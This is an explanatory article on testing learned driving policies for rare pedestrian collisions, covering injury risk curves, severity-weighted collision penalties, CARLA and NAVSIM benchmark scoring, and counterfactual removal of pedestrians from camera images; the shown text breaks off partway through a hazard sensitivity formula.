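# Testing learned driving policies for rare pedestrian collisions before deployment

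## Learned driving policies and why pedestrian collisions are hard to test for

A learned driving policy is software that determines how a car moves and is trained on recorded driving or by trial and error, rather than built from rules written by engineers. Older automated cars use a sequence of separate programs to detect objects, predict where they will go, and plan a path. An end-to-end model replaces these programs with one jointly trained network that turns sensor data into a planned path. A company must decide whether a learned policy is safe enough before putting it on public roads, but it has the least data on the collisions that matter most to that decision.

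Pedestrians and cyclists are vulnerable road users, meaning people on the road without a vehicle body around them. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (Wang, Dogar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 World Health Organization figure that pedestrians account for about 22% of road deaths worldwide. But collisions with pedestrians are very rare per mile driven, so a test that samples ordinary driving will almost never contain one. A policy's average score over ordinary driving would barely change even if the policy would hit every child who ran into the road.

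### From camera images to a planned path

*Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the inputs to these policies. They include images from perhaps six to eight cameras around the car, the car's speed and steering angle, sometimes distance points from a laser scanner (LiDAR), and for some models an instruction in words. The policies usually output a series of waypoints, which are positions the car should reach at fixed future times, but some output steering, throttle and brake commands directly.

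One example is the public dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo described in *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The policy receives eight camera views, the car's motion over the past four seconds and one of three commands (left, right or straight on). It must return the path for the next five seconds, at four waypoints per second. The distance between waypoints shows the planned speed. At 8 metres per second they are two metres apart, and they get closer together when the car is due to brake. A separate controller turns the waypoints into steering and braking.

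For example, a child might step out from behind a parked van on a residential street, 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 8 m/s (about 29 km/h). Until then, the camera images show the van but no child, and the policy plans to drive straight on. In the next few images, the child is only partly visible. A working policy will respond with waypoints that are closer together and end short of the child, and the controller will brake. The next images will then be taken from slightly closer to the child, with the car moving slightly slower.

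Time to collision is the number of seconds until two road users would touch if neither changed speed or direction. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) computes it for a pedestrian in the car's path as (d − 2)/v, where d is the distance in metres and v is the speed, and computes the deceleration needed to stop in time as v²/(2(d − 2)). For the child at 12 metres, that gives 1.25 seconds and 3.2 m/s², which is firm braking but well within a car's ability. If the plan takes half a second to change, the car has travelled four metres and needs 5.3 m/s². After a full second it needs 16 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver on any road.

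Simulated collisions have happened on the same timescale. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested two published policies in a scenario where a child runs across the road on a stormy night. LEAD, which combines cameras with LiDAR and radar, alternated between braking and accelerating before hitting the child at 20.7 km/h, 1.2 seconds after the child first appeared in its camera images. SimLingo, which uses only cameras, hit the child at 35.9 km/h, 0.65 seconds after the child appeared. This is a single, unusually hard scenario, but it shows how little time a policy can have to respond correctly.

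### Imitation, reinforcement and language

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded human or expert driving. In its simplest form, training adjusts the network to reduce the average distance between its path and the driver's path over all recordings. Hu and colleagues describe the method as simple but say that it performs poorly in situations unlike the recordings and that the network may learn to rely on a cue that merely accompanies the right action.

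*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) tested an imitation-trained policy in CARLA, a driving simulator that most academic groups use, on a scenario in which a parked car pulls out. The policy slowed down before the parked car had moved, apparently because it recognised the arrangement of parked cars. When the policy's car was placed less than six metres from the parked one, the policy predicted normal driving at 36 km/h, which led to a collision. A policy could similarly learn to slow for a familiar row of vans without learning anything about children.

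In a simulator, the "expert" that a student network learns to imitate is often a program that reads positions straight from the simulator, so it can brake for a child while a van still blocks every camera's view. The student then gets a training example in which the car brakes for no visible reason. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) limited the expert to what the student's sensors could pick up and made it more cautious where perception is unreliable. On one set of long simulated routes, the student's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1, although the expert drove no better than before. The driving score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction.

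Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, usually in a simulator. The simulated car can hit a child thousands of times, and each collision lowers the reward by an amount the designers chose. The policy can therefore learn from collisions, which recordings of safe driving don't contain. This requires a very large number of trials, a reward that somebody has to write, and a simulator realistic enough that what the policy learns also works on real streets. Teams often combine imitation and reinforcement learning. *IRL-VLA* (2025) describes a policy trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, with a second trained model supplying the rewards.

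A vision-language-action model is an end-to-end model built on a network that first learned from images and text. Engineers then teach it to drive by imitation, reinforcement or both, so the name does not specify the training method. Hu and colleagues reasonably expect the network's broad knowledge to help in rare situations, but the evidence on pedestrians is not encouraging so far. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the three vision-language-action models responded to a pedestrian no better than the three policies without language training. Reasoning in words also takes time, and the policy has little time to respond in the van scene.

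A model's answer about what the car should do can also contradict the path it plans. One query in *CausalDriveBench* (2026) gives the model camera images from the past 1.5 seconds, the command to turn left and a speed of 3.99 m/s. The model is then told to suppose that a person steps off the far kerb onto the crossing. It must answer yes or no on whether the car must brake or steer, and provide six waypoints. A model could answer "yes" and still return waypoints that run through the crossing, and the car follows only the waypoints.

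### Why recordings contain almost no pedestrian collisions

Waymo's search of its own driving logs found little relevant material. Xu and colleagues ran an automatic filter over 6.4 million miles of logs to find difficult and unusual situations, and 6,888 miles passed. Human reviewers kept about a third of those, or 0.03% of the total. Pedestrians are only one of the eleven categories in the remaining data, which also include road works and stray furniture, and nearly all of the situations ended safely.

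Larger studies of ordinary drivers do record crashes. The largest, the American SHRP 2 study, followed more than 3,500 people over some 34 million miles and, according to *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024), recorded about 2,000 crashes and 7,000 near-crashes. That is about one crash of any severity per 17,000 miles, and few of these crashes involve a pedestrian. Driving more does not help much. *Dash2Sim* (2026) notes that within a fixed operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which a system is intended), each extra hour of fleet driving brings mostly more of the common situations.

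Large crash datasets tend to contain the wrong kind of data for camera-based driving policies. *VZCrash* (Bianconcini, Piñeiro Monteagudo et al., 2026) provides records of more than 31,000 real crashes from a fleet of 73,010 commercial vehicles, but each record consists of acceleration, rotation and GPS speed, so a camera-based policy cannot learn from it what the road looked like a second before impact.

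Because of this gap, nothing in the training data marks the limit of acceptable driving. *The Case for Negative Data* (Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) notes that three of the most used datasets, nuScenes, nuPlan and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, contain only safe driving. In simulation, Gerstenecker and colleagues found that their policy, which had no examples of imminent collisions to learn from, carried on driving normally and often accelerated after hitting something. Rare scenes also have little influence on training. If the training program averages over all recorded moments and the van scene makes up one in ten thousand, handling that scene correctly barely reduces the network's average error.

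In a related experiment, Patrikar and colleagues tested whether examples of failure help a general vision-language model judge proposed manoeuvres. With only examples of safe driving to consult, the model recognised 27% of the manoeuvres that human annotators called reasonable. Adding written reports of real crashes raised that to 53%, but lowered the share of unsafe manoeuvres it caught from 68% to 50%. The researchers attribute this drop to the small collection of reports. When no similar crash turned up, the model seems to have treated that as a sign of safety.

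Testing has a similar problem. A test set taken from the same recordings compares the policy with careful drivers on days when nothing went wrong. A test fleet also can't drive anywhere near enough miles to prove a low rate of pedestrian deaths on the road. Testers therefore have to construct dangerous situations themselves.

### Scenarios, open-loop tests and closed-loop tests

Testers construct a scenario, which is a specified traffic situation with the starting positions and behaviour of everyone in it. Wang and colleagues used a very simple one, in which a car approaches a zebra crossing at 30 km/h while a pedestrian stands two metres from the kerb and four metres from the centreline of the car's lane. No other road users are present. The researchers varied the time the car still needed to reach the crossing, from 6 to 18 seconds, and the characteristics of the simulated pedestrian. Besides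 collisions, they measured post-encroachment time, which is the time between the car and the pedestrian passing the point where their paths cross. This measure identifies near misses, which a collision count leaves out.

An open-loop test compares a policy's planned paths with a recorded drive, and the plans don't affect what happens next. Suppose a human driver once met the child behind the van and braked in time. The tester feeds the images from that drive to the policy and measures how far its waypoints lie from the human's path. If the policy brakes late, the next image still comes from the human driver's position, so braking late doesn't lead to a collision in the test. Xu and colleagues add that several paths may be acceptable, while the recording contains only one. The distance measure also ignores whether the plan stops too early or too late. If the human stopped half a metre short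 of the child, plans that stop one metre earlier and one metre later have the same error at the end of the path, but the later one hits the child.

In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change the scene it sees next. If it brakes late for a child, the car gets closer, the next image shows this, and the run can end in a collision at a measurable speed. The results depend on whether the simulated child moves like a real one and the simulated images resemble camera images. Open-loop tests use real images but don't show the consequences of the policy's actions, so a serious assessment needs both kinds of test.

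### Detecting, responding and weighing severity

If the van scene ends without a collision, the car may have braked for the child, or it may have been moving slowly anyway. Yang and colleagues point out that in published results, a policy that never reaches the pedestrian because it plans short paths scores as well as one that yields. A single score combines the answers to three questions that need to be answered separately.

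If a car's driving software is split into separate programs, a tester can check whether it detected a pedestrian by reading its list of detected objects. An end-to-end model may not produce such a list. Sahu and colleagues checked by eye when the child appeared in the camera images, which shows when the child was visible but not whether the network detected the child. A collision in their test could therefore be a failure to detect the child or a failure to respond correctly after detection.

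A policy that has detected a pedestrian may still not change its plan safely. *PlanT 2.0* tests planning separately from detection by giving the policy a ready-made list of objects, so it cannot overlook a listed pedestrian. When the researchers raised the speed limit in a scene with a crossing pedestrian, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian. The policy did not receive its own speed as an input and apparently inferred it from the limit. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) measures how far a plan shifts when a hazard appears, but warns that the size of the shift does not show whether the response is safe, so it also measures clearance from the hazard.

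To test whether a policy treats hitting the child as worse than other collisions, the van scene must be made harsher, so that the car can no longer stop in time. Steering into the side of the van would damage the vehicles, while going straight on could kill the child. A policy that weights all collisions equally has no basis for choosing the van, however well it detects the child and however quickly it responds. The weighting can also affect how the car drives before there is anyone to detect. A driver who cares about the small chance that a child is there slows down beside parked vans. At 5 m/s instead of 8, the same child at 12 metres leaves two seconds and requires a deceleration of only 1.25 m/s².

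### From a measure of harm to a release decision

To test a policy before deployment with these distinctions in mind, testers first choose a measure of harm, usually the probability of a serious or fatal injury at a given impact speed. They then check on recorded scenes whether a pedestrian changes the planned path at all. Next, they search for adversarial scenarios, which are chosen or optimised to make the policy fail, and run them in closed loop with pedestrians and images that are as realistic as possible. They count the collisions and exclude the unavoidable ones using a reference driver model, which is a mathematical model of an attentive, competent human. They weight the remaining failures by how often each scenario occurs in the operational design domain to estimate the probability of hitting a pedestrian per mile or per hour. They also check the simulator against trials on a closed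 track, with dummies in place of people. The results go into a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company, and in some places a public authority, uses the safety case to decide on release, and later crashes on public roads reveal failures that the tests missed.

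## How severity enters injury estimates, training objectives and benchmark scores

Severity is how much harm a collision does. Testers usually express it through an injury risk curve, which gives the probability of an injury of a given grade at each impact speed. Researchers fit these curves to data from real crashes with known impact speeds and injuries. Engineers could use the same curve to set a collision's penalty in training or its weight in a test score, but most training objectives and scores use a few round numbers instead.

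### Injury risk for pedestrians and car occupants

*A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2025) relates injuries in 202 pedestrian crashes to impact speed and the height of the vehicle's front end. According to Auto Connected Car's *How Tall Vehicles and Fast Speeds Increase Pedestrian Risks* (2024), the probability of a serious injury rises from 9% at 15 mph (24 km/h) to 52% at 35 mph (56 km/h) for a car of median height, and from 11% to 91% for a pickup of median height. The same driving policy would therefore do more harm in a pickup than in a car, even if it hit people equally often and at the same speeds.

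Injury risk curves usually have the logistic form P = 1/(1 + e^(a − bv)), where v is the impact speed and a and b are fitted numbers. Fitting this curve to the two figures for the car gives a = 4.11 and b = 0.0744, with v in km/h. The risk of serious injury is then 13% at 30 km/h, 24% at 40 and 40% at 50. These values are interpolated, so Monfort and Mueller's own fit may differ from them between the two speeds.

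Curves also differ between countries and decades. *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compares the new American curves with German ones. The American curve for cars is close to the German curve, while pickups pose the same risk at lower speeds. An older AAA Foundation estimate, based on American crashes from 1994 to 1998, puts the risk of severe injury at 10% at 16 mph, 50% at 31 mph and 90% at 46 mph.

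For deaths, one widely used formula comes from German crash records of 2,127 pedestrians between 1999 and 2007. Porav and Newman (2019), in *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision*, give it as

P = 1/(1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09v)),

with v in km/h. For car occupants in a frontal crash they use P = (Δv/71)⁴, where Δv is the change in the car's speed during the crash, in miles per hour.

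Δv, the change in a party's speed during the collision, explains most of the difference between the two groups. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) calculates it for each party as the closing speed multiplied by the other party's share of the combined mass. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. If the car hits an equally heavy parked car at the same speed, its speed changes by 25 km/h, and its occupants also have seat belts and a crumple zone. The table applies Porav and Newman's two formulas to several impact speeds.

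| Impact speed | Pedestrian dies | Occupant dies, car hits an equally heavy parked car | Occupant dies, car hits a rigid wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 1.5% | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| 50 km/h | 8.3% | 0.23% | 3.7% |
| 70 km/h | 35% | 0.9% | 14% |
| 80 km/h | 57% | 1.5% | 24% |

At 50 km/h, a pedestrian hit by a car is about 36 times as likely to die as an occupant of a car that hits a parked car. This estimate comes from two old, simple formulas that leave out the person's age, but newer work also finds that pedestrians are at greater risk. *Safe speeds* (Lübbe, Wu and Jeppsson, 2022) estimated risk by closing speed and age for several kinds of road user. According to a summary by Autoliv, a maker of car safety equipment, the risk of serious injury reaches 10% at 25 km/h when a car hits a pedestrian and at 55 km/h when two cars collide head-on.

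The estimated risk depends as much on the grade of injury as on the choice of formula. At 50 km/h the German formula gives an 8% risk of death, while the interpolated American curve gives a 40% risk of serious injury. The Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025) notes that "life-changing injury" has no common definition. Most studies instead set a 10% limit on the risk of an injury scoring three or more on the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades a casualty by their worst single injury. An engineer who counts only deaths will give much less weight to the slower collisions typical of residential streets.

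### Collision penalties in training

Imitation learning normally has no term for severity. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) describes several policies that learn by L1 loss, the sum of the absolute differences between planned and recorded coordinates. Like the distance measure in open-loop tests, this loss does not depend on whether a plan that stops too late would hit anyone.

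One of these policies, TransFuser, also learns to mark vehicles, pedestrians and lanes on a map of its surroundings, with a second loss that penalises labelling errors. Recognising pedestrians better reduces this loss, but the loss does not depend on whether the planned path runs through them. Any preference for sparing pedestrians must come from the recorded drivers' behaviour, and the recordings contain almost no situations where a driver had to choose between hitting a person and hitting something else.

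In reinforcement learning, the simplest choice is a fixed penalty for every collision. This gives the policy an incentive to avoid collisions, but not to make unavoidable ones less severe. If a child appears so close that the car will hit them whatever it does, the penalty is the same at 50 km/h as at 30 km/h, although the risk of death under the German formula is 8.3% at 50 km/h and 1.5% at 30 km/h.

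Some engineers therefore scale the collision penalty by the car's speed. Porav and Newman describe an earlier automatic braking system, by Chae and colleagues, that used such a penalty for hitting pedestrians. Collisions were so rare in training that learning was unstable, so the engineers had to keep replaying stored collisions to the policy. In tests, the system hit no pedestrians when the time to collision was at least 1.5 seconds.

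### When a larger penalty changes the manoeuvre

A higher penalty for hitting pedestrians doesn't always change what the policy does. In an invented example, a car can either brake in its lane, with a 10% chance of hitting a pedestrian, or swerve, with a 20% chance of hitting a parked car and no chance of hitting a pedestrian.

Suppose braking has a 0.10 probability of hitting a pedestrian and swerving has a 0.20 probability of hitting a parked car. With a penalty of 10 for either collision, the expected penalty is 0.10 × 10 = 1.0 for braking and 0.20 × 10 = 2.0 for swerving, so the policy should brake. Raising the pedestrian penalty to 15 raises the expected penalty for braking to 1.5, which is still below 2.0, so the decision doesn't change. With a pedestrian penalty of 30, the expected penalty for braking is 3.0 and the policy should swerve.

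The choice changes to swerving when the ratio of the two penalties exceeds the ratio of the two probabilities, which here is 20% to 10%, or 2. If the swerve had a 50% chance of hitting the parked car, the penalty ratio would have to exceed 5. Injury estimates give a much larger ratio than designers usually choose. At 50 km/h with one person in the car, the two formulas above give a ratio of about 36. With four people in the car, the ratio would be about 9, which is still high enough to make swerving the choice.

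This example leaves out property damage and assumes that the policy has the correct probabilities. It also assumes that the swerve endangers nobody else, which may be false on a real street.

### Experiments with different penalties

Porav and Newman compared a uniform penalty with an injury-based one in the CARLA simulator. They generated situations in which the car was between 0.25 and 1.5 seconds from a collision, at speeds from 1 to 30 m/s, with up to ten other cars and ten other pedestrians nearby. The policy received small images in which every pixel was correctly labeled, for example as "pedestrian" or "vehicle". One network compressed the image, a second predicted what would come next, and a third used both outputs to steer and brake.

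The uniform reward was minus one for each person involved in a collision, whether pedestrian or car occupant. The injury-based reward was minus the sum of their estimated risks from the two formulas, so how much a pedestrian counted relative to an occupant depended on the speeds.

The researchers also tested a car that braked hard in a straight line. They scored all three using the injury formulas and reported the pedestrian results as a probability of "severe injury", although the pedestrian formula estimates the risk of death. The table gives the results for the shortest warning times.

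| Time to collision and speed | Braking only | Uniform penalty | Injury-based penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s, 10 m/s | 0.89% | 0.17% | 0.05% |
| 0.5 s, 20 m/s | 5.40% | 2.46% | 1.09% |
| 0.5 s, 30 m/s | 6.08% | 2.86% | 3.49% |
| 0.75 s, 20 m/s | 0.36% | 0.19% | 0.17% |
| 0.75 s, 30 m/s | 1.65% | 1.80% | 1.63% |

Most of the improvement over braking came from steering, since the policy trained with the uniform penalty achieved much of it too. The injury-based penalty helped further at 10 and 20 m/s with half a second to go, but at 30 m/s it led to worse results than the uniform penalty. One possible reason is that the formula's risk curve flattens at high speed. At 30 m/s (108 km/h) the formula gives a 94% risk of death, so the injury-based penalty for hitting a pedestrian is almost the same as the uniform one. The figures have no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due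 to chance.

The experiment supports injury-based penalties only for the last second before a crash, assuming perfect recognition of pedestrians and that nobody else brakes or moves out of the way. For ordinary driving, a penalty based only on deaths could be too weak. The penalty for hitting a pedestrian at 20 km/h would be 0.006, which even a modest reward for progress could outweigh.

Li and Okhrin chose fixed penalties for a policy meant to handle whole traffic scenes. The policy loses 10 points for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road, so it is penalised as heavily for driving onto an empty verge as for hitting a child. It gains 25 points for reaching its destination. Ignoring the smaller rewards for speed and progress, a manoeuvre with a 70% chance of arriving and a 30% chance of hitting a pedestrian has an expected reward of 0.7 × 25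 − 0.3 × 15 = 13, which is higher than the reward for never arriving.

The researchers trained several versions on 1,300 traffic scenes from Waymo's recordings and evaluated them on 75 others. They measured risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the estimated harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The version trained with only the reward above posed an average risk of 0.398 to other road users, the highest of all the versions. That reward included the higher penalty for pedestrians and cyclists, so the penalty was not enough to make the policy safe by this measure.

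The improvement came from a separate cost function with three parts: the average risk over everyone in the scene, the inequality between their risks, and the worst harm anyone could suffer. When the researchers subtracted this cost from the reward, the risk to others fell to 0.158. Their full method instead limited the cost and replayed rare high-risk moments more often in training. At the strictest limit, the risk was 0.071 with the extra replay and 0.165 without it. Replaying these moments more often therefore seems to have mattered about as much as defining the cost function.

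All three parts of the cost treat road users equally. A pedestrian gets more protection only because the harm formula gives a higher value for someone outside a car. The researchers say extra weights for vulnerable road users would be easy to add, but they did not test any. They also did not compare penalties of 10 and 15 with two equal penalties, so the study can't show whether the five-point difference protects anyone. Their figures combine the risk to pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles.

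*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a driving policy without collision penalties. The policy learns in CARLA from a reward for driving at a suitable speed, staying in its lane and steering smoothly. When an object detector finds a person, bicycle, motorcycle or animal during training, a vision-language model describes the danger, for example that a pedestrian is crossing ahead. The training program turns this description into a lower target speed, and the policy loses reward for exceeding it. The finished policy drives without the language model.

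In the experiment without penalties, hitting a vehicle still ended the training run, but hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist did not. Ending a run acts as a penalty because the policy loses all the reward it could still have collected. Training therefore discouraged hitting vehicles more than hitting people.

Huang and colleagues compared their policy, DriveVLM-RL, with two others trained in the same way. ChatScene-PPO is rewarded for smooth driving. VLM-RL is rewarded based on how closely the scene matches two fixed sentences, one about a clear road and one about two cars that have collided. VLM-RL hit vehicles least often, in 17% of recent runs, but had the most collisions with vulnerable road users over the whole of training, about 608, compared with 556 for ChatScene-PPO and 476 for DriveVLM-RL. VLM-RL seems to have learned to avoid only cars because its reward described only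 car crashes.

The researchers overstate DriveVLM-RL's advantage when they call it decisive. By the end of training, 27% of its recent runs still included a collision with a vulnerable road user, compared with 33% for ChatScene-PPO and 34% for VLM-RL. Its total number of such collisions varied by about 175 around the average across three training attempts. Its runs also averaged 865 metres, compared with 1,390 for ChatScene-PPO, so DriveVLM-RL had about 0.32 runs with such a collision per kilometre and ChatScene-PPO had about 0.24.

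The results on test routes were better. DriveVLM-RL's average collision speed was 0.69 km/h, compared with 4.59 km/h for VLM-RL and 3.91 km/h for ChatScene-PPO, but these figures include collisions with vehicles and objects. Huang and colleagues don't report how many collisions with vulnerable road users occurred under policies trained with the penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how many the penalty would have prevented. It does show that a policy can learn some caution around people from descriptions of danger alone, but at 27% of runs, that caution is far from enough to replace a penalty.

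### Collision terms in benchmark scores

The CARLA leaderboard, an online ranking of driving policies in the simulator, gives pedestrians more weight than vehicles in the penalty factor of its driving score. In version 2.0, as CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* sets out, each infraction multiplies the factor by a fixed number: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for a vehicle and 0.65 for a static object. The current version, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, uses

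penalty factor = 1/(1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ),

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is 1.0 for a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle and 0.60 for a static object.

The two versions of the formula give almost the same score after a single collision. Hitting one pedestrian halves the score in both, and hitting one vehicle multiplies it by 0.60 in the old version and 0.59 in the new one. They differ more when infractions accumulate. Two pedestrian collisions multiply the score by 0.25 in the old version and 0.33 in the new one. If a policy has already hit three vehicles, also hitting a pedestrian lowers its remaining score by half in the old version but by only about a quarter in the new one.

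Under the new coefficients, a pedestrian collision also carries the same penalty as running four stop signs, at 0.25 per stop sign. Driving too slowly carries a penalty of up to 0.4 for each quarter of the route, so a car that crawls the whole way could be penalized more than one that hits a pedestrian once.

Neither version takes impact speed into account. For the two collisions in Sahu and colleagues' stormy-night scenario, at 20.7 and 35.9 km/h, the German formula gives a risk of death of about 0.6% and 2.5%, but CARLA's coefficient would be the same for both. Averaging over routes also makes a collision hard to notice. A policy that completes 100 routes perfectly except for hitting one pedestrian scores 99.5, compared with 99.6 if it had hit a parked car instead. CARLA also reports the number of each type of infraction per kilometre, which is the first figure to check for pedestrian safety.

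Bench2Drive, a benchmark of short routes in CARLA, uses both a driving score based on CARLA's penalties and a success rate, which is the share of routes a policy finishes in time without an infraction. Under the success rate, killing a pedestrian and scraping a parked car each count as one failed route.

NAVSIM takes the path a policy plans at one moment in a recorded drive and simulates the car following it for four seconds, while everyone else moves as they did in the recording. According to Dauner and colleagues, the score combines progress, comfort and time to collision, then multiplies the result by a factor for collisions that are the policy's fault. That factor is 1 if the policy causes no collision, 0.5 if it causes one with a static object such as a traffic cone, and 0 if it causes one with a vehicle, a pedestrian or a bicycle.

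The zero is a heavy penalty, but it is the same whether the policy hits a child or an empty parked car, and at any speed. Readers therefore can't tell from a NAVSIM score which one the policy hit. The table shows how much of the score remains after one collision.

| Score | Pedestrian | Vehicle | Static object |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA 2.0 | 50% | 60% | 65% |
| CARLA 2.1 | 50% | 59% | 62.5% |
| NAVSIM (2024) | 0% | 0% | 50% |

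All three scores would favour braking in the invented example. Under CARLA 2.1, braking loses 0.10 × 50 = 5 points on average and swerving loses 0.20 × 41 = 8.2. Under NAVSIM, braking loses 10 points on average and swerving loses 20. If swerving risked hitting a traffic cone instead of a parked car, both options would lose 10 points under NAVSIM, so a policy would score no worse for accepting a one-in-ten chance of hitting a person to avoid a cone.

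*Quantitative Evaluation of Autonomous Driving in CARLA* says that existing measures generally provide no way to compare the severity of different failures, and proposes a broader set. Reporting every pedestrian collision separately with its impact speed, and applying an injury risk curve to those speeds, would address this more directly. Testers can later combine the results into a severity-weighted total, but they can't recover the speeds from a total calculated without them. A benchmark's overall ranking does not predict how policies behave near pedestrians, so it can't replace these results.

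### Arguments for and against explicit severity weights

The main argument for explicit weights is that every objective already contains some. A uniform penalty weights hitting a pedestrian the same as hitting a parked car, even if the team never discussed that choice. If engineers write the weights down, other people can examine them and work out, as in the example above, when they would change the car's behaviour. Injury data also provide a starting point that doesn't depend on an engineer's taste. Porav and Newman point out that their reward needed no hand-picked weights because the injury formulas supplied them.

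Someone must still choose whether to count deaths or serious injuries, and whether a car with four occupants should count four times as much as a pedestrian. The formulas leave open who that should be. Porav and Newman say they are offering a framework, not a judgement on the correct way to measure severity. Li and Okhrin cite the Moral Machine experiment, which found that people's preferences about whom a car should spare vary widely between cultures. They also describe a planning method that weights its ethical criteria according to regional guidelines, which would give public authorities part of the decision. That seems better than leaving it to whoever writes the training code, but authorities would have to specify numbers they have rarely had to state before.

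A high penalty for hitting pedestrians could make a policy too cautious to be practical. Huang and colleagues trained one policy with a reward of minus one for a collision and zero for everything else. It travelled 14 metres per run in training, and on the test routes it averaged 0.45 km/h and reached no destinations. Another policy, VLM-RM, had no collisions on the test routes because it covered only 3.6 metres on average. These results show that a collision count means little without the distance driven. They are not evidence that a high pedestrian penalty must stop a car, since the policies failed mainly because their rewards did too little to encourage movement.

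High weights can also make a policy swerve or brake unnecessarily when it is unsure what it sees. With a penalty ratio of 36, a policy should accept a 20% chance of hitting a parked car to avoid any chance above about 0.6% of hitting a pedestrian. Few perception systems can reliably tell a 0.6% chance from a 0.1% chance, so a shadow or a poster of a person could make the car swerve. This is a good reason to also test severity-weighted policies on scenes without pedestrians and count unnecessary swerves and emergency stops.

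The available experiments give little sign that protecting pedestrians shifts risk to the car's occupants, though the last objection also concerns other road users. In Porav and Newman's tests, the injury-based policy never left occupants at higher risk than straight-line braking. The policy with the uniform penalty sometimes did: at 20 m/s with 0.75 seconds to collision, occupants' risk was 0.75%, against 0.60% for braking and 0.12% for the injury-based policy. In Li and Okhrin's study, the full method also reduced the risk to the policy's own car, from 0.082 to 0.029.

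The evidence is weaker for other road users. Swerving away from a child can take the car towards a cyclist in the next lane, so the average risk can fall while the cyclist's risk rises. Li and Okhrin include an inequality term that discourages this, but they report a single figure for everyone outside the car. Testers would need to report risk separately for pedestrians, cyclists, the car's occupants and people in other vehicles to find out who gains and who loses.

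## Testing whether a pedestrian changes the planned path

A severity weight can only protect a pedestrian if the pedestrian affects the plan. Testers can check this with a counterfactual edit, a change to one element of a recorded scene. They remove the pedestrian from the camera image, give the edited image to the policy and compare the new plan with the old one. If the two plans are the same, the policy was not responding to the pedestrian, even if the original plan looked safe.

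### Causal confusion in imitation learning

A policy can slow down near pedestrians because it is responding to something else in the scene. The recordings used in imitation learning show what the driver did but not why. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that the network receives the same inputs as the driver but isn't told which of them caused the driver's actions. Causal confusion occurs when the network relies on an input that didn't cause them.

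*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified this problem. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a brake indicator light. The light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so a network can learn to brake when the light is on. Once the network controls the car, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network may never start braking.

The car's own motion is a more common misleading cue. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes policies that learn to repeat their previous action, which works while the road is clear but fails when a child steps into it. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), simple networks that receive only the car's own state can match camera-based policies on nuScenes when scored by distance from the recorded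 path. Most of that dataset is straight driving, where keeping the same speed is nearly always right. A low distance error is therefore no evidence that a policy responds to pedestrians.

Gerstenecker and colleagues found similar shortcuts by editing simulated scenes. Their policy steered around roadworks even when the researchers moved them to the opposite lane. When they removed the cones but left the warning sign, the policy planned to drive into the sign. It also treated the car's angle as evidence that the road was clear. When the researchers rotated the car by 10 to 15 degrees, the policy planned to drive at normal speed despite oncoming traffic, because the expert it imitated had only started to pull out when the road was clear.

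Some training methods aim to prevent causal confusion. *GABRIL* (2025), for example, uses human gaze records to guide the network towards relevant parts of the image. But a tester who receives a finished policy still has to find out what it responds to.

### Removing the pedestrian and comparing the plans

Yang and colleagues tested six released policies on real frames with a pedestrian in or close to the car's path. They located the pedestrian in the front camera image, traced the outline with a segmentation network and used a second network to replace the pedestrian with plausible background. For the one policy that also uses LiDAR, they deleted the distance points on the pedestrian. Because some policies use several cameras, they kept only frames in which no other camera showed the pedestrian.

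They then checked the edits with an object detector that was not part of any of the policies. It found the pedestrian in all the original images and in 8.5% of the edited ones.

A plan may also change because the policy is sensitive to any change in the image. For comparison, the researchers made a third version of each frame that kept the pedestrian but looked like night. They darkened the image, reduced its colours, and added a blue tint and noise. The detector still found the pedestrian in 89.9% of these images.

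Each policy planned a path for all three versions. The researchers compared the planned positions every tenth of a second over 2.5 seconds, using two displacement measures:

F = average distance between the original plan and the plan without the pedestrian

I = average distance between the original plan and the plan under night-style lighting

The ratio of the mean F to the mean I shows whether the pedestrian or the lighting moved the plans further. For the child who steps out 12 metres ahead of a car at 8 m/s, a good plan has the car brake at 3.2 m/s² and stop after 10 metres. Without the child, the car would cover 20 metres in the same 2.5 seconds. F would be about 3.4 metres, so if the lighting moved the plan by half a metre, the ratio would be about 7.

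### Five readings

Exposure is the length of the policy's planned path divided by the length of the human driver's path, taken as a median over frames in which the human drove at least half a metre.

Hazard sensitivity measures how much safer the plan becomes when the pedestrian is visible. It covers only cases that need a reaction, in which the plan made without the pedestrian comes within a metre of where the pedestrian actually went. The formula is

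HS = ¼ [ΔA + ΔC + ΔT + tanh(ΔS)],

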